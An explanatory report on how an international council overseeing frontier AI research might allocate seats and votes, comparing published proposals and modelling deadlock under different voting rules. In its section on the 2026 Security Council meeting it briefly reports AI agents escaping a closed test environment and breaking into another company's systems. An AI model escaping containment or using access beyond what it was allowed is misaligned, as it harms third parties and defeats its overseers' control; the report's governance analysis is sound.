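# International councils to oversee advanced AI research: national representation, appointments, deadlock and capture

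## What an international AI research council would do, and who wants one

An international AI research council would let governments jointly oversee research on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. In 2026 several AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees and a group of mostly European governments asked for some form of international control over the speed or safety of that research. The US government, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading companies, refused. As of December 2026, no international body can license, slow or stop an AI research project.

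International organisations tend to have the same structure. A *member state* is a country that has accepted the founding treaty and its duties. Representatives of the member states sit on the *council*, which makes decisions. A *secretariat*, the permanent staff under a director-general, prepares those decisions and carries them out. Under *equal representation*, each member state has one seat and one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as India's.

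A council is in *deadlock* when it cannot reach a decision under its own rules. *Capture* means that a state, a bloc, a company or the council's staff steers it to serve their own interests instead of its purpose under the treaty. *Legitimacy* is the belief among governments and publics that the council has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. An international council has no police, so it relies on that belief more than a national regulator does.

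The UN Security Council, where much of the 2026 debate took place, gives five of its fifteen members permanent seats and a veto, so representation is unequal. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that this arrangement still reflects the world of 1945.

### Four different jobs

People who call for international "oversight" of AI can mean very different things. A council might assess evidence, set standards, license or stop research, or run research of its own. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to sort these roles, had eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. It listed eight functions and grouped them into four model institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, a governance organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access to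 AI, and a project for safety research. The paper gave licensing no institution of its own and treated it as one possible part of monitoring, but licensing has since become more central to the debate.

A body that assesses evidence publishes reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model, and the UN now has a scientific panel on AI. A government that loses an argument in such a body loses only some of the wording of a report, but seats still matter. Ho and colleagues wanted broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and working groups made up mostly of scientists. They also warned that wide representation could make meaningful consensus harder to reach on a subject as uncertain as advanced AI.

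Standards carry more weight because states can enforce them by restricting market access. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets rules for air travel, and states keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict AI imports in the same way, so a seat on an AI standards body would also bring some influence over trade. Setting standards is slow, however, and they propose that a smaller group of frontier states might have to act first on urgent risks. They acknowledge that countries left out of this group at the start may be harder to enlist later.

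Licensing means deciding whether a particular company may start a particular project. To do that, a council has to know what is happening inside data centres, and probably has to send inspectors. Ho and colleagues argue that more intrusive monitoring is harder to get states to accept. Governments fear that inspectors will pass secrets to an adversary, and that the adversary will cheat undetected. The precedents are mixed at best. Verification was contentious in the negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention, and states never agreed on it for the Biological Weapons Convention.

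A council that ran research itself, as the physics laboratory CERN does, would give its members a share in the technology. They would have to decide who may use a system that could help design a vaccine or a weapon, and how to keep its code from leaking. Even a project limited to safety research would need access to AI companies' models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories with the most capable systems.

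Governments fight harder over seats on a council that has more power. A hostile majority on an assessment panel can embarrass a government, but one on a licensing council can halt the most valuable project in that government's economy. Equal representation makes the conflict worse, because most of the votes would belong to states with no frontier developer. Those states would lose little income if the council halted a project, but an accident would still harm them. Both sides have a fair objection, since states that host developers would have their industry voted on by others with nothing to lose economically, while the other states bear a risk they did not choose.

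### Who asked for what in 2026

The most direct request for a body with power over research came from OpenAI. In June 2026, Semafor reported, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international body to coordinate the leading AI efforts, including "slowing frontier development when needed." Anthropic also thought it would be wise to have the option to slow or temporarily pause research. Both companies were then filing to go public. Earlier that year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone.

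That last claim is the core of the case for a council, and AI company employees made it on 28 July in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their main worry was AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The statement, much of which is reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says companies and countries are both under pressure not to slow down on their own. It asks the US to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the frontier.

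The signatories asked for something narrower than a council. They wanted the ability to brake if needed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They left open who would decide to brake, and by what vote. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it was not purely a revolt of staff against management.

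By September OpenAI had changed its emphasis. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said the company wanted mandatory national rules in the United States first, then "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities and to deciding when development should slow or stop. Compatible national rules could work without a council. Each government would keep its own regulator and make its own final decisions, using common thresholds.

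On 21 September, in the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway brought together 22 states behind a declaration that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The signatories wanted binding safety measures. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, did not join them.

France convened the Security Council two days later. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, describes this as the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting followed a series of incidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their closed environment during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by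 the agents over five days.

Altman asked the ambassadors for international standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share news of safety failures. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions should not fall to "labs in San Francisco alone." Amodei asked for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing them for misuse and loss of control, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News ran as *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In these accounts, neither man asked for a council that could refuse permission for a training run, the long computation that produces a new model.

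Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and was one of Ho's co-authors in 2023, went further and called for licensing of frontier AI. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he described loss of control as a danger that no state can contain alone. But he rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the race is "the product of choices" and that the companies could slow down now. Altman partly agreed, telling the same meeting that OpenAI was not locked into a race, had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the preceding week.

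If a company can slow down alone, the case for a council cannot rest on companies being unable to do so. A better argument is probably that outsiders cannot rely on a company to judge when it should slow down, and that one company's caution does not restrain the others. Licensing would address both problems, but the licences need not come from an international council. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Aguirre heads, demanded that each country separately require a licence before development and another before release.

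British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported shared governance but also each country's freedom to choose its own AI technology, and he warned against technological cliques and "digital hegemony." His position falls short of accepting a foreign vote on Chinese research. The UN has started a yearly forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

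### The American objections

The day before the Security Council met, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he prefers to call superintelligence. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had used almost the same words about global governance at a summit in New Delhi in February (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The US position rests on several separate arguments.

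One objection is about who has the right to make laws for whom. The fullest account is Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, a Turkish report of Kratsios's speech to the Security Council. Kratsios said that the American people's representatives will legislate for the American people, and that other governments should do the same for theirs. He added that international dialogue must not drift toward global governance. The worry seems to be that a harmless forum today becomes a regulator later, which would explain why the administration resists even weak institutions.

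The administration also bases its case on growth and development. Kratsios said in February that AI adoption cannot lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control," according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said poorer countries were already falling behind in adopting AI and urged them to use it in health care, education, energy and farming. On this view, slowing AI globally would do the most harm to people who have not yet benefited from it. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued in June that governments should look at AI through "the lens of opportunity" and judge their sovereignty by whether they can contribute to the next breakthrough, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

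Rivalry with China also gives the United States a reason to resist a council. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States leads China by a lot and intends to keep the lead. As the leader, the United States would lose the most even if a council slowed every country equally, and it would lose more if China evaded the rules.

Finally, Trump doubts that the danger is real. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to predictions about climate change that he regards as failed. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had earlier called the existential threat a "hoax". Kratsios was more measured, arguing that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with a new global structure, and that the United States was already taking steps to keep progress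 safe.

Of these arguments, the doubt about danger is the weakest after the summer's incidents, which the companies themselves disclosed. The argument about lawmaking would hold whatever the evidence on risk. It applies directly to equal representation, which would give the United States one vote among dozens on research that happens largely on its soil. Altman made a similar appeal to accountable government when he asked for international cooperation. He and Kratsios both want elected governments to decide, but they disagree about whether those governments can do so separately.

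The administration rejects a foreign say over American research, but it is willing to hold back models itself. In the two months before the employees' statement, Nolan writes, it used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. It also leaves room for limited cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes talks with allies about joint responses to certain national security threats.

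Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that this leaves Washington alone, out of step even with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. That may be right about tone, but for a research council, how many governments are sympathetic matters less than whether the countries with the leading laboratories take part. Neither of the two largest of those countries backed the September declaration.

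### One decision, from nomination to compliance

Suppose a treaty nevertheless creates a licensing council with 60 member states, and a company in one of them wants to start a large training run.

Each government first has to fill its seat. In some countries the nominee may need *legislative confirmation*, the approval of a parliament or senate, and disputes unrelated to AI can delay that vote for months. If the treaty sets a *quorum* of 40, meaning that 40 members must be present before the council can act, then 21 empty seats are enough to keep it from acting.

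When a company applies for a licence, the secretariat staff who examine the application will get most of their information about the planned model from that company. The few people able to judge the application may have worked there or hope to. These conditions can lead to a favourable report even if nobody takes a bribe.

Then the council votes. Suppose 45 members attend and a decision needs a *supermajority*, a required share above one half, in this case two thirds or 30 votes. Twenty-five members want to allow the run and 20 want to forbid it. Neither side has 30, so the *default outcome* applies, which is what happens to a project when the council decides nothing. The same vote makes the company wait if the treaty requires a licence for every large run, but lets it start work the next morning if the treaty allows runs unless the council forbids them.

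Suppose instead that 30 members vote to forbid the run. The company's own government has to enforce the decision under national law, and it may have voted the other way. It can refuse, or it can issue the order and make little effort to check that the company complies. The other members need a way to detect violations. Ho and colleagues think large runs may be fairly easy to track because they need so much computing power, and they suggest inducements for states to take part, such as access to AI technology or computing resources. Members could withdraw those from a state that breaks the rules, or refuse to import its AI. These penalties work only if the states that control the chips and the big markets belong to the council. If the company's home state never joined, the council has no authority over the run. That would be the case for OpenAI and Anthropic if the United States stayed out.

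## How published proposals divide seats and votes

Hardly any published plan for international control of advanced AI gives each member one vote, as the 60-member council in the example above did. The plans with exact rules give most of the power to the countries that lead in AI, above all the United States, and two others give very little detail about who would vote. Most of the plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work as well as people can, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all of it.

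### Votes in proportion to shares

Under *weighted voting*, members have votes in proportion to, for example, the money they contribute or their population. The AI proposal that relies most on weighted voting takes its rules from Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite communications system.

Intelsat allocated votes by each member's use of the system, which members at first estimated from telephone traffic. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because of its traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, so the American share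 could never fall below 50.5 percent.

The United States was guaranteed a majority of the votes, but for fourteen important kinds of decision it needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still divided after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies were then enough, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them if the other four countries agreed.

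In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. The rules may still have mattered, because a European government that expected to lose in 60 days had good reason to settle early.

The United States could have built the satellite system alone. According to Forethought, it shared control because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries and needed foreign governments' permission for ground stations on their territory. It also accepted that its privileges were temporary. A new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the country used the satellites.

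The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this arrangement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress that he expects to be wrong in many specifics. His "Intelsat for AGI" would develop AGI through contracts with one or more companies, and its members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, so that China can join more easily.

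One proposal allocates votes by equity, meaning ownership shares in the project. The United States gets 52 percent and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 23 percent is sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote. The last 10 percent is for countries that stay out of frontier training and do not attack members. Half of that is divided equally among them and half by population. If every UN member qualified, each would get less than 0.03 percent from the equal half. A seat on the board of governors requires more than 1 percent of the investment.

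Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. MacAskill intends this, since it makes American membership more likely and decisions quicker. Major decisions include the principles that the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the main proposal, these need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders can block them.

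The draft treaty in the appendix drops the founders' requirement and asks only for two thirds of the vote share, which greatly weakens the allies. The United States, with 52 points, would need fewer than 15 more, which it could get from later investors even if all eight co-founders objected. It might even reach two thirds alone, because before any of the 23 percent is sold, it holds 52 of the 77 points in existence, or 67.5 percent. The same would be true if companies bought the whole 23 percent, since their shares carry no votes, unless the treaty counted non-voting shares in the total.

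Members promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the number of calculations in a training run) unless the organisation approves. This approval is the vote closest to licensing, but neither version lists it as a major decision, so it would seem to need only a simple majority, which the United States has.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so that nobody could use the model without two thirds of the parts. These measures might restrain the United States more than the votes do. The arrangement is provisional and would last until five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's allies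 could wait nine years for a better deal, but many of the important decisions about AGI could fall within the provisional period.

### Two governments with a veto each

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. An Executive Council would be in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected violations and appoint the director-general of a technical body for a four-year term, renewable once.

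The council acts by *consensus*, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The council may invite other countries to join its debates but not to vote. Only council members pay for the regular budget.

The two governments can also veto individual projects. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. A French company that wanted to train a model in that range in France would need approval from both sides, while the French government would have no vote on the limits. A third country that joined the council later would not get this veto, because the article names the United States and China, not the council's members.

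When the two governments disagree, the existing rules stay in force. This is a problem because the limits have to come down over time, though the default looks safe for a treaty that bans dangerous research, and Scher and colleagues were presumably content with it. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years a run at the legal limit could do what once took nine times as much computation. Their ban on certain research is supposed to slow this. The director-general can also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. One government that prefers looser limits can therefore restore them by refusing approval.

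The Executive Council bears only a slight resemblance to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, although the draft's commentary compares the two. The IAEA board has 35 seats, 13 for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 for countries elected by the wider membership, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). (The overview is informal and draws partly on conversations with language models, so its details call for some caution.) Board members have one vote each and normally decide by majority.

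Scher and colleagues leave any further council seats to negotiation. They expect countries with economic or military power to join only if membership serves their interests, and they want few governments involved because each additional one makes the treaty harder to change.

### Proposals that leave the votes open

An earlier plan for a single world project promises much wider participation but does not explain how that participation would work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one highly secure institution that alone may develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. The United States and China might lead the effort, but the founders would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Countries that would otherwise be bystanders could then "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development."

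"Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC): A Proposal for International Coordination on AI" does not specify a council, an allocation of seats or votes, a decision rule or a method for appointing a director. It is more specific about the researchers, whom MAGIC would choose for their expertise after checks for security risks and conflicts of interest, with "international representation as possible." The paper recognizes that openness and secrecy conflict, and suggests broad participation in the proposed moratorium but narrow participation in the most sensitive research. A country might therefore join the moratorium and share in the medical discoveries without having anyone working at MAGIC.

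*Taking control* (2023) also proposes MAGIC and says it would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. "Democratic" could mean one vote per country or votes allocated by population, which would put different governments in charge. It could also mean that only democracies vote, as MacAskill would prefer.

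*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that are strong in AI but cannot reach the frontier alone. They would pool their computing power, researchers and data to build frontier models. Bengio is one of the paper's 29 authors. The partnership is meant to help its members avoid dependence on the United States or China and, unlike a licensing council, would have no authority over those countries' laboratories.

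Abecassis and colleagues deliberately leave representation to the founding members. They want member states to oversee appointed leaders who can act on their own, and they want to avoid the slow search for consensus that has hampered some earlier projects. They do not say who would appoint the leaders or how the members would vote. They cite several precedents, including CERN and the fusion project ITER, whose voting rules are very different from each other.

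CERN has 23 mostly European member states with one vote each. Its council aims for consensus but normally decides by majority. Equal voting was controversial when governments were designing CERN, and outside observers pressed for weighted votes. Members contribute money according to a formula, so the large contributors pay more for the same vote. They can probably accept this because a decision about a particle accelerator seldom threatens a member's main industry.

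ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Votes are proportional to contributions, which gives the EU 45.6 percent and the other six 9.1 percent each. Many important decisions, however, must be unanimous, including the budget, the choice of director-general, the admission of new members and changes to how members share the costs. India, with a fifth of the EU's votes, can block these decisions as effectively as the EU can.

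Of these three older projects, only ITER had the United States, China and Russia among its founding members. They may have joined because no rival can outvote them on essential matters, though a shared interest in fusion energy and the lack of any near-term commercial product must also have helped.

### Votes by tier, and a body with equal votes

In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a proposal written for the Future of Life Institute, Christoph (2024) tries to combine universal membership with extra influence for leading AI countries. States are sorted into three tiers by their AI capabilities. Each starts with 100 votes in the top tier, 50 in the middle or 25 at the bottom. Top-tier states get additional votes for their technological contribution, and middle-tier states get them for population. Companies and civil society organisations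 together have 200 votes, as many as eight bottom-tier countries.

Critical decisions need two thirds of all weighted votes. Christoph also specifies that "no member or coalition can exercise more than 40% of total voting power." These rules conflict if any group of members voting together counts as a coalition, because a group large enough to pass a critical decision would hold more than 40 percent of the votes. The treaty would have to define a coalition more narrowly, perhaps as a formal alliance, which would give governments a reason to coordinate informally. The assembly also elects a smaller Executive Council, which includes company leaders and gives no one a veto.

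One signed treaty, the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), gives its members equal votes. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from a European standards project in China. The members include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States.

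WAICO's council needs two thirds of its members for a quorum and, if it cannot reach consensus, decides by two thirds of those present and voting (Magliveras 2026). Magliveras, a professor of international law, calculates that 13 of the 29 original signatories could carry a decision, but the correct figure is 14 if only the quorum of 20 attends and nobody abstains. He is more concerned that the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so a few governments could run the organisation until the others ratify.

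WAICO's main tasks are training, technical cooperation and matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. It is not a licensing body, and a government that loses a vote there does not have to shut down a laboratory.

### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | Who has a seat | Votes | Decision rule | Who appoints the leaders | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Countries with more than 1% of the investment | By equity: US 52%, eight other founders 15%, countries in good standing 10%, later buyers 23% (no votes for companies) | Simple majority; two thirds for major decisions, plus two thirds of founders in the main text only | Not specified | The US; also any four founders on major decisions, in the main text only |
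| Draft superintelligence agreement (2025) | The US and China at first, others by negotiation | Equal within the council, none outside it | Consensus | The council appoints the director-general | Each council member |
| MAGIC (2023) | Membership open to all states; no council described | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Oxford blueprint (2025) | Left to the founding bridge powers | Not specified | Not specified, but should avoid long consensus processes | Not specified | Not specified |
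| IAIGO (2024) | All member states, companies and civil society | 100, 50 or 25 base votes per state, with extra votes for the top two tiers; 200 for companies and civil society together | Simple majority on procedure; two thirds on critical decisions | The assembly elects the Executive Council | More than a third of the weighted votes, on critical decisions |

None of the five proposals clearly gives every member state an equal vote on whether a research project may go ahead. The draft superintelligence agreement gives equal votes to only two countries.

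### The case for equal seats

A treaty binds a state because the state consented to it. Every member of a licensing council would give up the same right to decide what research may happen on its territory, so it seems fair that each should get the same vote. Most international organisations follow this principle of sovereign equality. Forethought's overview cites figures for 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War. About 45 percent decided by majority with equal votes, 35 percent by unanimity and 20 percent by weighted votes.

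The organisations that weight votes are mainly development banks and bodies that regulate trade in a commodity. Their members can agree on what to measure, such as capital paid in or the volume of exports. For AI there is no obvious measure. Weighting votes by computing power would favour the United States, which according to Abecassis and colleagues has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the EU. The United States could then meet a two-thirds requirement alone. Weighting by population would favour India and China. Votes could also follow exposure to harm, but no one knows how to calculate it. Equal votes avoid the need to agree on a measure.

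Any measure used to divide votes will go out of date. The International Monetary Fund weights votes by a formula based on the size of each economy. Changing the shares requires 85 percent of the votes, and the United States is the only country that can block a change alone. According to Forethought's overview, the United States now has too many votes while China and Europe have too few. Countries' shares in AI could shift much faster than their shares in the world economy, and the countries whose shares had fallen would be asked to give up votes.

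Equal seats also protect small states from decisions that others make at their expense. Under Intelsat for AGI, the major decisions include whether a non-member is in good standing. A country that loses that status loses its benefits and its access to AI-related trade. The founders could do this to Kenya without any African country's vote. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that developing countries are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI and cannot restrain global technology companies by themselves. MacAskill concedes that his choice of members is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population," but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control.

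Countries without laboratories would probably accept a council more readily if they had a full vote on it. Their acceptance matters because developers may move to countries that a ban does not cover. Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and many still complain about their small share at the World Bank and the IMF. China has taken up the theme. In June, Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state magazine, published a call for developing countries and smaller states to have a stronger voice at the Security Council. The same call urged the five permanent members, including China, to coordinate among themselves on major proposals, which would not put all states on an equal footing.

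WAICO's quick start is only weak evidence for the argument about acceptance, because governments risked little by signing. The organisation offers help with AI and does not police it. Equal votes may also give members less influence than they appear to. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralistic in practice or will adopt standards that China has written.

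### The case against equal seats

Giving every country an equal seat would not represent people equally, because a coalition of small countries could outvote governments that represent most of humanity. The objection that countries have unequal economic stakes in AI is weaker, because a country's exposure to an AI accident does not depend on how many chips it owns.

Critics can also object that most governments lack the experts to judge a training run, which is probably true today. But talent is more widely spread than computing power. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, according to Abecassis and colleagues. This figure somewhat overstates the talent available in those countries, since it includes people who left them for American laboratories. In any case, votes are a poor way to supply expertise, because a government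 with 50 percent of them can still send an ignorant delegate. A council whose members have equal votes can employ good scientists in its secretariat.

The states with most of the computing power may not join. In a council of 60 members with one vote each, the United States and China would have only two votes, despite having about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The other 58 members could pass any rule without them but would depend on them to carry it out.

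Powerful countries have accepted equal votes before, mostly in bodies where the votes had little effect. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the powerful ones made sure from the start that its resolutions would not be binding. Western governments accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, because it was mainly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. A licensing council would make binding decisions and would be of little use if a country could leave whenever it lost a vote.

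The nearest precedent for licensing is the International Seabed Authority, which issues permits for deep-sea mining. Each member has one vote, but council decisions also need a majority within each of several groups of states, such as the main investors and consumers of minerals. According to Forethought's overview, the United States wanted weighted votes and refused to join. It also had other objections, and the Senate has never approved the underlying convention, so the voting rule only partly explains why the country has not joined.

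Weighted votes might not persuade the United States to join either. Kratsios objects to foreign governments making rules for Americans, and that objection applies to any council that can overrule Washington, as MacAskill's could if four founders blocked a major decision. MacAskill hopes that the allies could bargain with Washington. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could threaten to withhold equipment that American chip supplies depend on, and he suggests they form a coalition first. Forethought's Intelsat report also argues that the United States needs its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. But a country that joins under such pressure will probably want a veto.

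If decisions require unanimity or consensus, every member can have an equal seat without fear of being outvoted. ITER settles its most sensitive questions this way, but it has seven members who have worked together for two decades, and its product is still experimental. On a licensing council with 60 members, the same rule would let any one government block a decision.

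## How voting rules lead to decisions or deadlock

A council with equal seats can decide by simple majority, by unanimity or by any threshold in between. A stricter rule makes agreement slower but binds fewer members to decisions they voted against. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) argue that nobody has found a good way to make decisions quickly while protecting members' interests. They consider every voting system now in use "controversial and unsatisfactory", and blame this more on the difficulty of the design problem than on the selfishness of great powers.

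### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

The legal scholars Posner and Sykes distinguish *decision costs* from *exploitation costs*. Decision costs are the time, bargaining and concessions needed to collect enough votes. Exploitation costs are the losses a decision imposes on the members who are outvoted. Requiring more votes raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs. In a council of 15, a simple majority lets eight members overrule seven. If a decision needs ten votes, at most five members can be outvoted, and if it must be unanimous, none can.

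The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described much the same trade-off for national constitutions in 1962. They argued that the best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs, and that it would be unanimity if bargaining cost nothing.

According to Forethought's summary, Posner and Sykes expect looser voting rules among states with similar interests, which lose little when outvoted, and among patient states, which can wait to win later votes. They therefore expect clubs of rich countries to have looser rules than organisations that mix rich and poor countries.

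A council that licenses AI research has strong reasons both to require broad agreement and to decide quickly. Governments with and without AI companies have a lot to lose from a licensing vote, so each has reason to want a voting rule that requires a large majority. But companies release new models every few months, and a council that takes a year to agree will be ruling on technology that is a year old.

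Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting as a remedy. Members buy votes, and the total cost rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. A government with much at stake could outvote several that care little, but it would have to pay heavily. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon. In an AI council, it would also favour the richest governments unless every member received the same budget of voting credits.

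Another argument for strict voting rules concerns enforcement. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models an organisation whose members comply only when it is in their interest, and finds that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. Majority voting is easier to sustain when members usually want the same things, since a country that loses today will probably agree with the next decision. A country with frontier AI companies might not be able to expect that, because it would face the same kind of question repeatedly and might lose nearly every time.

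States can also protect themselves against being outvoted by keeping a right to leave, though a licensing council could hardly offer one. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those with majority or weighted voting than in those that decide unanimously.

### Which organisations choose unanimity

The previous section's figures on how common each voting rule is, such as 35 percent for unanimity, come from Blake and Payton's *Balancing design objectives* (2015). Their data cover about four fifths of the qualifying organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. They recorded the original rule for ordinary decisions in each organisation's highest body. They define unanimity by each member's power to block a decision alone and have no separate category for consensus, so the 35 percent appears to include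 consensus rules too.

Small organisations are the most likely to choose unanimity. Blake and Payton estimate the probability at about 50 percent for an organisation with five founding members, about 25 percent for one with 15, and almost zero for one with more than 40. These estimates exclude security and economic bodies, and organisations with a major power among the founders. In an organisation of average size, a security mandate raises the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and an economic mandate raises it by 36, unless the organisation is a bank or regulates a commodity.

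One explanation is that governments want a veto where their core interests are at stake, but give it up in large organisations because some member would always be using it. Organisations use weighted votes when they cannot work without certain members, which can then demand more influence in return for joining.

A licensing council with 60 members would have features that favour different voting rules. Frontier research affects both security and the economy, which favours unanimity. The size of the membership favours majority voting, and the council's dependence on the few countries that control chips and laboratories favours weighted votes. This may be partly why the proposals for AI differ so much. The data can't show which proposal is right, because they cover what governments agreed to and not how well it worked.

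Formal rules also matter in organisations that seldom vote. Blake and Payton note that a consensus at the International Monetary Fund generally means that directors with enough votes to carry the decision already support it. The others see no point in forcing a vote they would lose.

### Fifteen equal seats

Suppose that a council has 15 members with one vote each, and that each approves a proposal with the same probability, independently of the others. The proposal then passes with these probabilities:

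| Votes needed | Each member approves with probability 0.9 | Each member approves with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | more than 99.9% | 50% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 99.8% | 15% |
| 15 (unanimity) | 21% | 0.003% |

The 21 percent figure is 0.9 raised to the 15th power. The probability for the ten-vote rule is the sum of the probabilities of getting exactly 10, 11, and so on up to 15 approvals. When each member is as likely to approve as to refuse, all 32,768 combinations of votes are equally likely. At least ten members approve in 4,944 of them, and all 15 approve in only one.

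So a proposal that each government is 90 percent likely to support fails about four times out of five if the vote must be unanimous. With 60 members, it would pass about once in 550 attempts. For an even chance at that size, each government would have to be almost 99 percent likely to approve.

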